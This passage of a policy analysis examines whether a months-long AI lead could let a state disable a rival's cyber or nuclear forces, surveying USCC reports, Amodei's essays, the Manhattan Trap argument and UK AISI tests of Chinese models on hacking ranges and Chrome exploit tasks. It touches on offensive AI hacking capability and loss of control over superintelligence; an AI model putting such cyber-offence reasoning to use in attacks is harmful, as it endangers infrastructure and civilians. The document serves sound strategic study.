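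Harris and Harris largely agree with the critics that a national project would provoke China. They don't think anyone could hide it, because it would use so much electricity, and intelligence specialists told them that spreading the computers over several sites would leave the links between sites too exposed. They expect China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort, perhaps by delivering generators and transformers late. They think the contest could end in open war, even nuclear war, but that mutual sabotage is more likely. They argue, however, that a rival would have the same reason to attack even without a national project, because private companies are already trying to build what they call superintelligence and the rival may believe them.

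This answer is somewhat persuasive, but it overstates how alike the two cases are. Beijing might tolerate a company selling a powerful product more readily than a government programme whose declared purpose includes delaying China. The answer is most persuasive if Chinese leaders already see the companies as an arm of the American state.

Harris and Harris are also unsure whether anyone could control a superintelligence. They point out that a denial capability is useless if it behaves unpredictably, and they would rather build narrow tools until researchers have solved the control problem. Unpredictable behaviour would matter even more in a disarming cyber strike, which allows only one attempt.

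Harris and Harris's interviews also gave little support to a government-run laboratory. Most of the specialists they asked, including some officials, doubted that the government could manage one day to day. The Department of Energy might supervise it, but the large cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. Harris and Harris therefore suggest a partnership in which private investors keep earning returns and the government pays for security, control and oversight.

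### The commission's later reports

USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* does not include an AGI programme among its public key recommendations. One of its ten key recommendations, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the commissioners dropped the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI, repeated it or replaced it with something more ambitious.

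In the same report, the commissioners came closer to an argument about cyber power, though mainly in connection with quantum computers. They wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy" and gain a "likely persistent advantage in intelligence and targeting". They added that being first in quantum computing could have irreversible strategic consequences because so many of the world's systems depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers exchange secrets without already sharing a key. A large enough quantum computer could break the forms of it now in common use.

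Breaking encryption would help with some steps of an attack like Stuxnet. An attacker could read an enemy's messages to learn how its systems worked, and could forge the digital signatures that show software to be genuine. Stuxnet's builders had to use stolen certificates for this. The attacker would still have to make the systems fail and keep them from recovering. Defenders can also switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and USCC wants Congress to fund that work. The commissioners claimed a lasting advantage in spying and aiming weapons, which is considerably less than the power to prevent retaliation.

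The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had positioned itself inside American critical infrastructure and might be able to disrupt electricity, communications, water, banking and transport in a crisis. This is the most concrete cyber threat the commissioners described, and it doesn't involve AI. It is useful evidence for one premise of the first-strike argument, that a state can gain access to important targets well before any war. But the commissioners described the intrusions as a rehearsal for "coercion below the threshold of war", in which China would try to frighten the United States or slow it down while American missiles and submarines stayed ready to fire.

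The commissioners wanted Congress to ban imports of Chinese energy storage systems that allow remote monitoring, and to require power companies to identify the Chinese components in their most important equipment. They also proposed that China be allowed to use the most advanced American chips only by renting them through the cloud. Providers would have to verify their customers' identities and report any suspected military use or spying.

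By the time the commission published its next report, in November 2026, Chinese companies had found a way to rent the chips without such checks. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), drawing on CNBC, reported that the companies had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and other countries. The commissioners also said that China's armed forces were seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI, but they still saw a large gap in computing power, mainly because of American export controls. That week, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop the remote access.

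The 2026 report contains 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). One theme is stronger cybersecurity at home, according to *美國會報告* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* quotes a passage that lists Chinese "cyber operations targeting U.S. critical infrastructure" separately from "AI-enhanced influence campaigns". The commissioners there linked AI to propaganda and treated hacking as a threat that already existed without AI.

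Earlier in 2026, the commission's staff had also paid more attention to how countries use AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but mainly covers how China's freely available AI models help its factories gather industrial data. The staff warned that even successful controls on chips for training AI might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way. A country could build such an advantage over years without being the first to reach AGI.

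### Congress and two administrations

Before the race for AGI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired before he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned in its 2021 final report that AI was deepening the threat from cyberattacks. The commission was concerned about Russia, China and others getting into American networks, stealing data and interfering in politics. These harms are serious, but they can all occur without a government losing any of its weapons.

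In his national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden told the government's AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of new models before release, including tests of whether they could aid offensive cyber operations. He also told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of its own. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI development as a race for dominance, but it too calls for testing the most advanced models for cyber risks. It also proposes a centre through which operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI-related threats.

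Both administrations took AI-assisted hacking seriously enough to want evidence about it. Their tests could show whether a model was good at finding flaws or writing exploits, but not whether a state using it could disable an opponent's forces.

The bipartisan House task force on AI published its report in December 2024. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, describe its proposals as focused on the global race for leadership in AI innovation. Three months after the report, senators heard testimony from Mitre about a strike on a rival's cyber forces, but this was an outside expert's view, not a finding by Congress.

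Congress has since taken a much smaller step than the crash programme that the USCC proposed. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study future AI systems, including AGI, and to prepare policy for them.

By November 2026, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, some members of Congress were more worried about Chinese AI inside the United States. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already used them widely and that much of this use was hard to track. The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars.

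The committee also found that Chinese models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. An adversary able to exploit such a difference might already have a foothold in the companies that had installed the model, without having to break in. AI that was good and cheap enough for Americans to adopt would be sufficient for this, even if it was not the best in the world. The House Homeland Security Committee recommends finding out where the models are running, sharing information about threats and building a competitive American alternative. It also wants to penalise Chinese companies that extract capabilities from American models, a practice it believes accounts for much of China's apparent progress. If so, stopping the extraction could lengthen the American lead without a Manhattan Project.

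## AI company leaders on why democracies need a lead

The heads of AI companies have also asked the US government to protect the American lead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written several long essays on the subject. His main request is that the United States stop selling advanced chips to China. He thinks a country with far better AI than its rivals might be able to conquer them, and he lists hacking as one of several ways it could do so. But his case for a lead doesn't depend on hacking, and by 2026 he wanted the lead partly to allow time to make AI safer.

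### A coalition with military superiority

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies with "robust military superiority". This would make them strong enough "to avoid being undermined, conquered, or sabotaged" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He hoped they might turn their advantage into an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

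The United States had no serious rival after 1991, but Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons and could have retaliated at any time. The "eternal 1991" he described is therefore compatible with rivals that still have a working deterrent, and is closer to what Hendrycks and his co-authors call subnuclear dominance than to a strategic monopoly.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that AI companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". He added that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amadori and colleagues link this remark to the idea that an intelligence explosion would widen even a small gap. They count Amodei among those who hope to avoid a disabling strike on anyone, because a coalition that stayed ahead could put diplomatic pressure on the others instead.

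The same survey shows how a claim about hacking can broaden when repeated. Drawing on RAND and Aschenbrenner, Amadori and colleagues write that the weapons AI could produce include cyberwarfare that might completely disable "retaliatory capabilities". Mitre's splendid first cyber strike would disable only a retaliatory *cyber* strike. Because the survey omits the word "cyber", a reader could easily think that RAND had described the defeat of a nuclear deterrent.

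### Hacking and nuclear weapons in *The Adolescence of Technology*

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can run as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be one or two years away. If one state's military owned it and other states had nothing similar, he expects the contest to resemble a war between humans and mice.

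The weapon Amodei describes most fully is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, which he thinks could defeat any military in the world. He gives hacking less attention, but writes that sufficiently powerful AI "could likely be used to compromise any computer system in the world". That ability would give an attacker access to its targets, which is one of the hardest parts of an operation like Stuxnet. But Amodei is discussing surveillance here, and he goes on to describe a government that reads everybody's messages to find dissidents. He doesn't describe using the access to shut anything down.

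Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei is fairly hopeful about cyber defence. He worries less about terrorists using AI for hacking than for bioweapons, because cyberattacks kill far fewer people and defenders might keep up if they invest enough. He reconciles the two views in a footnote, arguing that even if hacking technology favours neither attack nor defence, other countries couldn't defend themselves against the country with the most powerful AI. This is plausible if the gap is very large, but he doesn't say how large it must be. A rival a few months behind might have AI good enough to find most of the same security flaws.

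He then considers the objection that a country facing conquest could threaten to use its nuclear weapons. He is "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent", because powerful AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect missile launches. Hacking the satellites would not by itself disarm a country, because its submarines could still retaliate.

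Amodei also suggests ways to get around a nuclear deterrent that still works. An invader might call the defender's bluff, since the defender might hesitate to start a nuclear war over a drone attack. Or an autocracy might gain control gradually through surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment for a nuclear response.

He concedes that these attacks may not be feasible, and describes no experiment or past operation suggesting that they are. He bases his conclusion on the stakes, which he considers too high to gamble on deterrence holding. He wants nuclear-armed democracies to protect their deterrents better, but doubts that anyone can know which protections would work. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but if the mere possibility of losing a deterrent justifies drastic precautions, China also has reason to fear an American lead, and perhaps to sabotage it.

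### A lead to spend

Amodei wants democracies to gain an AI lead and use it. He supports supplying AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies, partly so that intelligence services can "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which presumably includes hacking them. He also thinks a coalition far enough ahead could "contain" autocracies. These aims are offensive, but they fall far short of a surprise attack that prevents retaliation.

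He also argued that a lead would give democracies time. If export controls held autocracies back for a few years, democracies would have a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. In January 2026 he thought this would let them slow down only slightly. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on.

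In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Mythos, announced that spring, proved that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He was referring to their potential to disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security, a much smaller claim than that the model could disarm a state. He called for compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models for cyber and other risks. He also called for security standards that would make the models harder to steal, which would also protect the lead.

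By September, Amodei no longer thought a slight moderation of pace was enough. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had concluded that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about that summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his plan as having three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, then companies in democracies would coordinate with each other, and eventually the coordination would become global. In January, he had described himself as a sceptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI.

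Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead of China, so the size of their lead limits how much they can slow down. Suppose the best American models are six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If American companies work at half their normal pace for a year while Chinese companies keep to theirs, the lead is gone. Slowing down for safety therefore reduces the lead available for military superiority. A government that believed it needed all six months to be safe from a disarming strike could not slow down at all, which is one reason the size of the required lead matters so much. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead by withholding chips from China.

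### OpenAI on submarines and small leads

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his own case for democratic leadership in AI in a July 2024 op-ed, and he supported Amodei's pacing proposal in 2026. According to Kumari, the two great dangers Altman identifies are that people lose control of AI and that one person or company gains too much power. Neither danger involves one state disarming another.

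Some of his staff have examined military power more directly. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures from the military, government and national laboratories, none of whom felt confident predicting how AI would change relations between states. The paper's main worked example is AI speeding up undersea sensing. In that scenario, the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed by 2040, but the science available to anyone hunting it would already be fifty years beyond what its planners expected at the end of its service life.

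Pruet and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and superconducting sensors are exceptionally good at detecting this. Superconductors need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI is beginning to help researchers look for materials that work at higher temperatures, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even with such a material, navies would have to build and deploy the sensors on a large scale.

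They focus on submarines and say little about hacking, apparently because they thought public debate had already given hacking plenty of attention, not because they thought it mattered less. They do mention cybersecurity as an example of "spiky" AI, and note that advances in codebreaking could make it easier to forge an enemy's communications, which would risk misunderstanding and escalation.

The paper's discussion of small leads is the part most relevant to a disarming cyber strike. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of them permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking the stronger country's AI programme than by waiting. If AI suddenly provides a decisive advantage, waiting could be worse than war, so the weaker country has a stronger reason to attack first. A leader who announces that a few months' lead will be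 decisive in effect tells rivals that they are in the second situation.

### From military power to export controls

Amodei's argument for withholding chips has roughly six steps:

1. AI far more capable than people may arrive within a few years.
2. A country that has it could overpower a country that doesn't.
3. Only comparably powerful AI can defend against it.
4. A lead may grow by itself, because each generation of AI can help to build the next.
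5. China is the autocracy most likely to get ahead, and its government could use the power for repression and conquest.
6. Chips and the machines that make them are the greatest bottleneck, and China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity.

He concludes that refusing to sell chips, chip-making tools or data centres to China would keep it behind during the years that matter most. He likens such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

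Only the second step might need a disarming cyber strike, depending on the victim. Drones and better factories could be enough to overpower a country without nuclear weapons. To overpower the United States, an attacker would have to defeat or get around its nuclear deterrent, and Amodei suggests hacking as one of several methods. Hacking becomes much more important if the lead is short, because drones and submarine sensors take time to manufacture. The claim that a six-month lead would let China disarm the United States therefore depends on hacking or another method that needs no factories. Amodei's argument doesn't need hacking, because he writes about a gap of several years.

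He also has reasons for export controls that don't involve a war between great powers. He fears that autocracies could use AI to repress their own people so thoroughly that nobody could ever overthrow the regime, even if no country could defeat the others. A reader who thinks a disarming strike is impossible could still support the controls to prevent that repression.

A belief in disarming cyber strikes may even weaken the case for controlling chips. If military AI needs relatively few chips, as the USCC thought likely, China might obtain enough to run its AI hacking systems despite the controls. Amodei could reply that the side with the best models wins, and that training them takes enormous computing power. Pruet and colleagues treat as open whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing resources could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. They propose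 measuring how quickly each country could redirect its computers to national purposes in an emergency. A country with more chips could still be at a disadvantage in a crisis if those chips were scattered among private companies.

Amodei also doesn't think the controls can delay China for more than a few years, because it will learn to make its own chips. He sees this as a reason not to sell chips now. He argues that China is determined to build its own chip industry regardless, so sales would help it without making it dependent on American suppliers.

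### Does the argument feed a race?

Critics often complain that Amodei hasn't shown how a lead in AI would become power over other countries. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He also doubts that the United States could count on controlling AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. In January, Amodei argued that AI would also speed up research and the manufacture of drones, which would make the other advantages less important, but he didn't estimate how long that would take.

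Others object to the coalition itself. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy is "fundamentally flawed" and harmful to American security. He says Amodei and RAND call it the "entente" and others privately call it "crush China". The magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing a dangerous technology to the US military, which it considers the world's most lethal. Amodei's own proposals partly address this. He warns that democracies might turn AI weapons on their own citizens, and wants to ban mass domestic surveillance and propaganda. Those limits would do little to reassure foreign governments, which would worry about the weapons' use abroad.

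Amodei's language may also make cooperation harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to *The Straits Times*, freelance policy adviser Falcucci points out that Amodei called China a "grave danger" and "militarily existential" in the same essay that asked for its cooperation. Falcucci would rather stress what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in talks on limiting nuclear arms.

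The first reactions from both governments were discouraging. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese leadership dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Beijing would probably have objected to export controls however Amodei had worded them, but a plan that ends in global coordination needs China's agreement.

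Amodei's main reply to the charge that he is racing to build AI is that other companies would soon build whatever Anthropic declined to build. He believes that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and that nobody could enforce a worldwide halt. This explains why an American company might hesitate to stop alone, but it is a weaker defence of seeking military superiority, because a country can keep up with a rival without trying to surpass it.

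### Commercial interests

The leaders making these arguments also benefit from them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have used competition with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Zuckerberg testified years before the recent essays on superintelligence, so companies could benefit from talk of a race without the idea of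 a decisive first strike.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to favour export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors while other companies lose the chip sales. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors that made a similar argument about leads, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The business news site Quartz said the January essay read partly as a "positioning statement".

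The September proposal drew the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself.

Amodei acknowledges the conflict of interest. He calls it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a danger, and says that they need close scrutiny. He also notes that the California and New York safety laws Anthropic supported exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which is a fair answer to the charge that it wants to burden small competitors. He writes that people warned him that speaking out against government policy would hurt Anthropic, but that its valuation instead rose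 more than sixfold in a year. This point is less convincing, because it suggests that speaking out did the company little harm.

Slowing the development of its own models would cost Anthropic far more than export controls do, so it would be better evidence that Amodei means what he says about risk. When he published the proposal, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was giving independent evaluators access.

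## The shared argument and the size of lead it assumes

Aschenbrenner, Mitre and Amodei disagree about what the United States should do and which forces a cyberattack would disable. But their claims about hacking rely on much the same reasoning, which none of them sets out in full.

A survey by Amadori and colleagues sorts expert opinion on AI into three "doctrines". Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Under the extinction doctrine, AI will become equally powerful, but people will lose control of it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without producing weapons that let one actor defeat everybody else. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these views, and Amodei is an example.

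Those who believe a lead in AI would bring dominance expect automated AI research to widen any lead and AI to invent and operate new weapons. According to Amadori and colleagues, the leader could then neutralise its opponents' defences in a "relatively cheap and risk-free manner". This is a very strong claim, because an attack on a nuclear power is free of risk only if the attacker knows in advance that it will succeed.

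### Six premises

For an AI lead to make a disarming cyber strike possible, and for the strike to happen, six things have to be true:

1. The leader's AI finds and exploits flaws faster than the rival repairs them.
2. The attacker can reach the systems that matter.
3. Intrusions can disable those systems together and for long enough.
4. The attacker can know beforehand that the strike will work.
5. The rival does not notice, catch up or act first.
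6. The leader's government controls its AI and is willing to strike.

These are hardest to satisfy if the strike is meant to prevent nuclear retaliation.

Mitre, Amodei and *AI 2027* all describe AI that could overwhelm a rival's cyber defences. Danzig is more cautious, because he expects AI to speed up repairs as well. The USCC commissioners recommended racing to AGI but did not discuss whether AI could overwhelm a rival's cyber defences.

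Fewer authors explain how the attacker would reach its targets. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably get into any computer, while Hendrycks and his co-authors argue this only for utilities. Aschenbrenner and Mitre don't say how the attacker would get in. In *AI 2027*, an air gap keeps at least one important target out of reach.

Aschenbrenner and Mitre assert that the systems would be disabled, but neither says for how long. Pimpale says they would need to be disabled only for the minutes before nuclear warheads arrive.

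Aschenbrenner, Mitre and Amodei don't explain how an attacker could know beforehand that the strike would work. Fearon and Pimpale do discuss this, and both treat it as a serious difficulty.

The dominance doctrine holds that the rival would not catch up because the leader's AI would keep improving faster. It does not explain why the rival would wait. Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy* both describe the leader's coming power as overwhelming, which gives the rival a reason to act first.

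According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance doctrine and the extinction doctrine differ in what they assume about control. Aschenbrenner thinks control may be so difficult that the leader has to pause for about six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

He doesn't recommend a strike, either. He wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He worries more about what China would do with a lead, though he writes that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions. These authors therefore fear a willingness to strike mainly in an opponent, and an opponent may fear it in the United States for the same reasons.

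### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. They accept the assumption of such an advantage to show that a race based on it would defeat its own purpose. They don't argue that either condition will hold.

Katzke and Futerman's first condition is a sudden leap in military capability. If superintelligence improved a country's forces only gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep roughly level. They could also see where the leader's project was heading and attack it before it succeeded. In a footnote, Katzke and Futerman allow that a leader might pull ahead through steady gains, but they think this less likely. They cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and infer that if AI progress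 is gradual, a country can remain competitive without being at the forefront.

The other condition is that superintelligence must undermine existing deterrents, particularly nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major American city to do it. By this standard, neither Mitre's strike on a rival's hackers nor the infrastructure weapon in *Superintelligence Strategy* would be decisive.

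A sudden leap would make some of the six premises easier to satisfy and others harder. The rival would have less time to notice and respond, but the attacker would also have less time to map the rival's networks, plant exploits and check that they worked. Katzke and Futerman add that a leap makes loss of control more likely. Methods for controlling one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have little time to find replacements.

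Katzke and Futerman also think a racing country faces a dilemma over espionage. Its rivals may keep pace if they can steal its research, and may attack if they can't. The country could escape this dilemma only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they had a good chance of winning the race. They doubt that anyone could hide a project that needed so much electricity, equipment and staff. And if the rivals think they can win, the race is probably close and the leader has little lead to use.

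Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries would do better to hold back together. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same, since 10 is better than 2, but a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

They give another example in which the United States believes there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. Inspections that lowered its estimate for China to below 10 percent would reverse that decision.

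These examples assume that governments care mainly about survival. A government that wanted to dominate the world might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and it would also be the most willing to carry out a disarming cyber strike.

### The leads that authors assume

| Author | Date | Target | Means | Lead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Much or all of a military; nuclear forces | Hacking; mainly drones, sensors and missile defence against nuclear forces | One to three years, or "mere months" after an intelligence explosion | Gulf War comparison; no source on hacking a military |
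| USCC | November 2024 | None named | AGI in general | None given | Figures on chips, cloud computing and models |
| Katzke and Futerman | December 2024 | A rival's military, including its nuclear deterrent | Superintelligence; no particular weapon | A sudden leap; no length given | None; they assume the advantage for the sake of argument |
| Mitre | March 2025 | Cyber retaliation | Finding and exploiting flaws in cyberdefences | None given | Thought experiment |
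| Hendrycks and colleagues | March 2025 | Critical infrastructure | A cyberweapon | No length given | Two general sources on "superweapons" |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | A rival left "blind and defenseless" | Hacking | Six months, posed as a question | Events in a scenario |
| Danzig | July 2025 | An opponent's software, in order to deter | Early patching and hidden exploits | "Perishable"; no length given | His judgement; how fast Chinese companies copy |
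| Amodei | January 2026 | Any country, perhaps including nuclear powers | Drones, hacking, finding submarines | A gap of several years | None for feasibility; he argues from the stakes |
| Pimpale | 2026 | Nuclear forces | Missiles and interceptors, with hacking to delay a launch | A sufficient lead, then two to five years of building | Calculations from existing weapons |

Only Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* connect hacking with a lead of months.

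Aschenbrenner also wants a longer lead for safety reasons. He thinks a two-year lead would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe, whereas a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". He also measures leads in computing power, and suggests that better American algorithms might soon be worth as much as having a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times as large. But he expects China to steal the algorithms, and so erase most of that lead, unless the companies improve their security.

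An argument that measures a lead in months also needs to define the endpoint. Predd and colleagues report that in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players' estimates of how long the government had to respond depended on how they defined AGI. Two officials could agree that China was six months behind and still disagree about whether the United States had already reached that endpoint.

### What a lead of six months means

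Suppose that AI in two countries improves at the same rate, and that the length of task it can do, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. If one country is *L* months ahead, its AI can do tasks 2^(L/4) times as long as its rival's can. This factor is about 2.8 for a six-month lead and 64 for a two-year lead. For Aschenbrenner's range of one to three years, it is between 8 and 512.

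The speed of progress matters as much as the length of the lead. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, previously found slower progress in hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a doubling time of roughly eight months for cyber tasks. At that rate, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of only 1.7, and a two-year lead to a factor of 8.

If an intelligence explosion cut the doubling time to one month, a six-month lead would be a factor of 64, the same as a two-year lead in the original example. This is probably the best way to understand Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of only months could be decisive. The same arithmetic clarifies the dominance doctrine's claim that a lead widens by itself. While both countries improve at the same steady rate, the factor for the original six-month lead stays at 2.8. It grows only if progress speeds up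 or the rival falls further behind.

The multiples 2.8 and 64 compare the length of the tasks that each country's AI can do, not the countries' military power. If the trailing country's AI can do hacking tasks that would take an expert 20 hours, the leading country's AI can do tasks of about 57 hours with a six-month lead, or 1,280 hours (32 working weeks) with a two-year lead. If breaking into a command network takes 40 hours of expert work, either lead gives the leading country an ability that the other lacks. If it takes 10 hours, both countries can do it. If it takes 2,000 hours, neither can, even with the two-year lead.

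Dean's hacking horizons are based on a 50% success rate, and a strike that failed against half its targets would leave plenty of forces to retaliate. The number of attacks a country can run at once depends on its computers as well as the quality of its models. The victim doesn't need equally good AI to disconnect a cable, switch to a radio or fire a missile.

### How large the gaps are now

No public test compares the hacking abilities of the American and Chinese governments. The available figures compare AI models, and many of them compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer.

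In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

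GLM-5.2 did worse on The Last Ones, where it only matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The Last Ones is a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. But a range is closer to a real operation because the model has to carry an attack through many stages.

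A lead of a few months can correspond to a large difference in what models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint British and American tests of a newer Chinese model. On the range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole range in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers also asked the models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

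For AI in general, the research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch combines many tests into a single index, and counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher outright, the gap would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch finds that the leading score rises by 14 points a year.

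These comparisons don't measure the gap between countries, because some American models are open-weight and some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index describes the performance gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7 percent in March 2026. That doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch, because even a small difference in scores may take months to make up.

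Public tests can also make a follower look better than it is, because companies can train their models to score well on them. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure of four months, the true gap would be nearly eight months.

Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, well short of Aschenbrenner's one to three years but close to the six months in *AI 2027*. Anyone who applies the argument to current gaps must therefore rely on the short-lead version, which requires either an intelligence explosion or hacking that can disable a military almost as soon as the AI exists. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thinks safety might require would also use up most or all of a lead this size.

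The measured gaps leave out several factors that could make the real lead longer or shorter. Epoch notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, so a government with private access to one could be further ahead than the measured gap. Theft could shorten the lead within days. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability it saw in April 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

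A lower price may partly make up for a model's lower quality. AISI estimates that one full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either of the two closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with a closed model. The extra attempts would help if the model failed by chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

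None of these figures includes the access that a state's hackers already have. Volt Typhoon got into American infrastructure without needing the best AI model. A country with better models but no such access would have to use part of its lead to gain it.

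## Whether AI can find and exploit flaws faster than a rival repairs them

The first premise concerns a race between attackers who look for flaws and defenders who repair them. An attacker can use a flaw until the defender has found it, someone has written a patch, and the people who run the affected computers have installed it. Finding the flaw may take less time than writing and installing the patch. One flaw that Stuxnet exploited remained unpatched for about seventeen months after a magazine described it.

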